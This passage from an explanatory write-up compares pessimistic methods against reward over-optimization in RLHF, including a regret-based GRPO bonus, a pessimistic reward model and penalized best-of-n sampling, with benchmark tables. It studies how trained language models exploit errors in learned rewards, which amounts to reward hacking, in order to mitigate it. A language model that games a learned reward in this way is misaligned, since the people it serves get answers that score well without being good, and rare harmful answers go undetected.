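A language model can't list every possible answer, so Wang and colleagues turned the regret rule into a change to the training score. They built it on GRPO, a common training algorithm. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers (16 in these experiments), and GRPO makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

In its exact form, the regret rule adds δ to the score of whichever answer has the largest r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ. Under the greedy policy, this quantity is 0 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C, so B's score rises to 1.8 and training shifts probability from A to B. The policy reaches equilibrium when A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4, where the quantity is 0.4 for both. Unlike a variance penalty, which lowers the scores of uncertain answers, the bonus raises the scores of neglected ones.

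The answer that should get the bonus may not be among the 16 sampled, so the main version of the method divides the bonus among the sampled answers, with weights based on e^((r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ)/τ). A larger τ spreads the bonus more evenly. This version also increases δ as the language model's answers move away from their starting point, because the learned scores become less reliable there. The extra computation is negligible.

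### The benchmark

The language model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has about half a billion parameters, and the learned reward model had about 184 million. A separate, stronger reward model, trained on human preference data from Anthropic, provided the held-out reward. Wang and colleagues also used this stronger model to tune the method's settings and to label 20,000 pairs of answers for improving the learned reward model, after which the two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs. The language model never trained directly on the stronger model's scores.

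The results are average improvements over the starting model across five training runs. PPO is an older algorithm that trains an additional network to predict rewards.

| Method | Peak held-out reward | Learned reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, divided bonus and growing budget | **1.43** | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one answer | 1.17 | 2.42 |
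| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Both versions of the regret method did far better than the worst-case-value method, but the simpler version did slightly worse than GRPO and PPO, which take no account of uncertainty. The other version's lead over GRPO therefore depends on dividing the bonus and adjusting the budget, not on the regret rule alone. Wang and colleagues describe searching over settings for the regret method but not for the worst-case-value method, which may have widened the gap between the two.

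The ensemble results are hard to compare with the rest because the ensemble's five reward models were small networks of different kinds rather than copies of the reward model the other methods used. The ensemble's low scores may be due more to weaker reward models than to a poor rule for combining them.

The peak scores also overstate how well every method would do in practice, since knowing when to stop training requires access to the held-out reward. Eisenstein and colleagues found that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models can overstate quality, and they found more over-optimization when they used a separate language model as the judge. Here the evaluator had labelled the learned reward model's data, so any bad habit that the evaluator rewards would count as quality.

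The benefit of the regret method depended on how accurate the learned reward was. With a larger reward model that agreed with the evaluator on 95.2% of pairs, the methods ended with similar results, as expected, since an accurate reward leaves little error to guard against.

### Experiments in which pessimism did better

Most other pessimistic methods lower each answer's score according to how uncertain that score is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the general form as r̂ − λs, where r̂ is the estimated score, s measures its uncertainty and λ sets the degree of caution. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), for example, the penalty grows with the distance between the reward model's internal representation of an answer and its representations of ordinary answers.

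In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) made the reward model itself pessimistic. Their method repeatedly finds answers that the current reward model scores highly and lowers those scores relative to the scores of a reference policy's answers. The reward model must still fit the human comparisons, which limits how far the scores can fall.

They trained models with a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and a larger language model judged the results against human summaries.

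| Training reward | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | **40.8%** |

Without a KL penalty, pessimism prevented a collapse. But the best pessimistic result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary method with its usual KL penalty, so on this task pessimism mostly substituted for the penalty. The gain was clearer in continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the true reward was known. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary method with a KL penalty and 95.0 for the best alternative.

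Worst-case reasoning worked here but did badly for Wang and colleagues, probably mainly because the two methods allow different errors in the reward. Wang and colleagues let the adversary change the score of any answer, however well the comparisons cover it, while Xu and colleagues allow only errors that fit the comparisons. Xu and colleagues also measure every policy against a reference, but that can't fully explain the difference. In the example with answers A, B and C, suppose the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time. With δ = 1, maximizing the worst-case improvement over this reference would leave the policy unchanged.

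Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied pessimism to best-of-n sampling. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers to grade-school maths problems. The network's predictions are worse for unusual answers, so they subtracted its prediction error from each answer's score. The language model had 3 billion parameters, and they measured how often the chosen answer was correct. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any number of samples, then the accuracy with 512 samples.

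| Choose by | GSM8K (grade-school maths) | MATH-500 (harder maths) | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | **82.6%, 81.1%** | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Smallest penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | **13.6%, 11.9%** | **22.9%, 22.1%** |

This is strong evidence for pessimism, because correctness doesn't depend on another reward model's score. On the two less familiar tests, ignoring the learned score and picking the most typical answer worked best. Like the Lavaland robot that falls back on its training behaviour, this method passes over good answers that are unusual.

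### Average quality and rare harm

These experiments measure the average quality of answers, which rare disasters barely change. If one answer in 1,000 were so harmful that it should score 20 points lower, the average would fall by 0.02, an eighth of the 0.16 gap between the regret method and GRPO. Win rates and accuracy are even less sensitive, because a catastrophic answer counts as one loss or one error, the same as a slightly clumsy summary or a slip in arithmetic.

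Human comparisons also show little about how bad a disaster would be. If one answer scores 5 points more than another, the formula for people's choices predicts that they will prefer it 99.3% of the time, and with a gap of 20 points they will prefer it practically 100% of the time. It would take very many comparisons to tell the two gaps apart, so a reward model may rank a dangerous answer last without learning how much worse it is than a poor one.

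A larger error budget doesn't solve this. Suppose answer A, which has a learned score of 1.0, is really worth −20. The set of plausible rewards includes this possibility only if δ is at least 21. With δ = 21, the regret rule gives A, B and C probabilities of about 35%, 34% and 31%, so the model would choose almost at random and still give the harmful answer about a third of the time.
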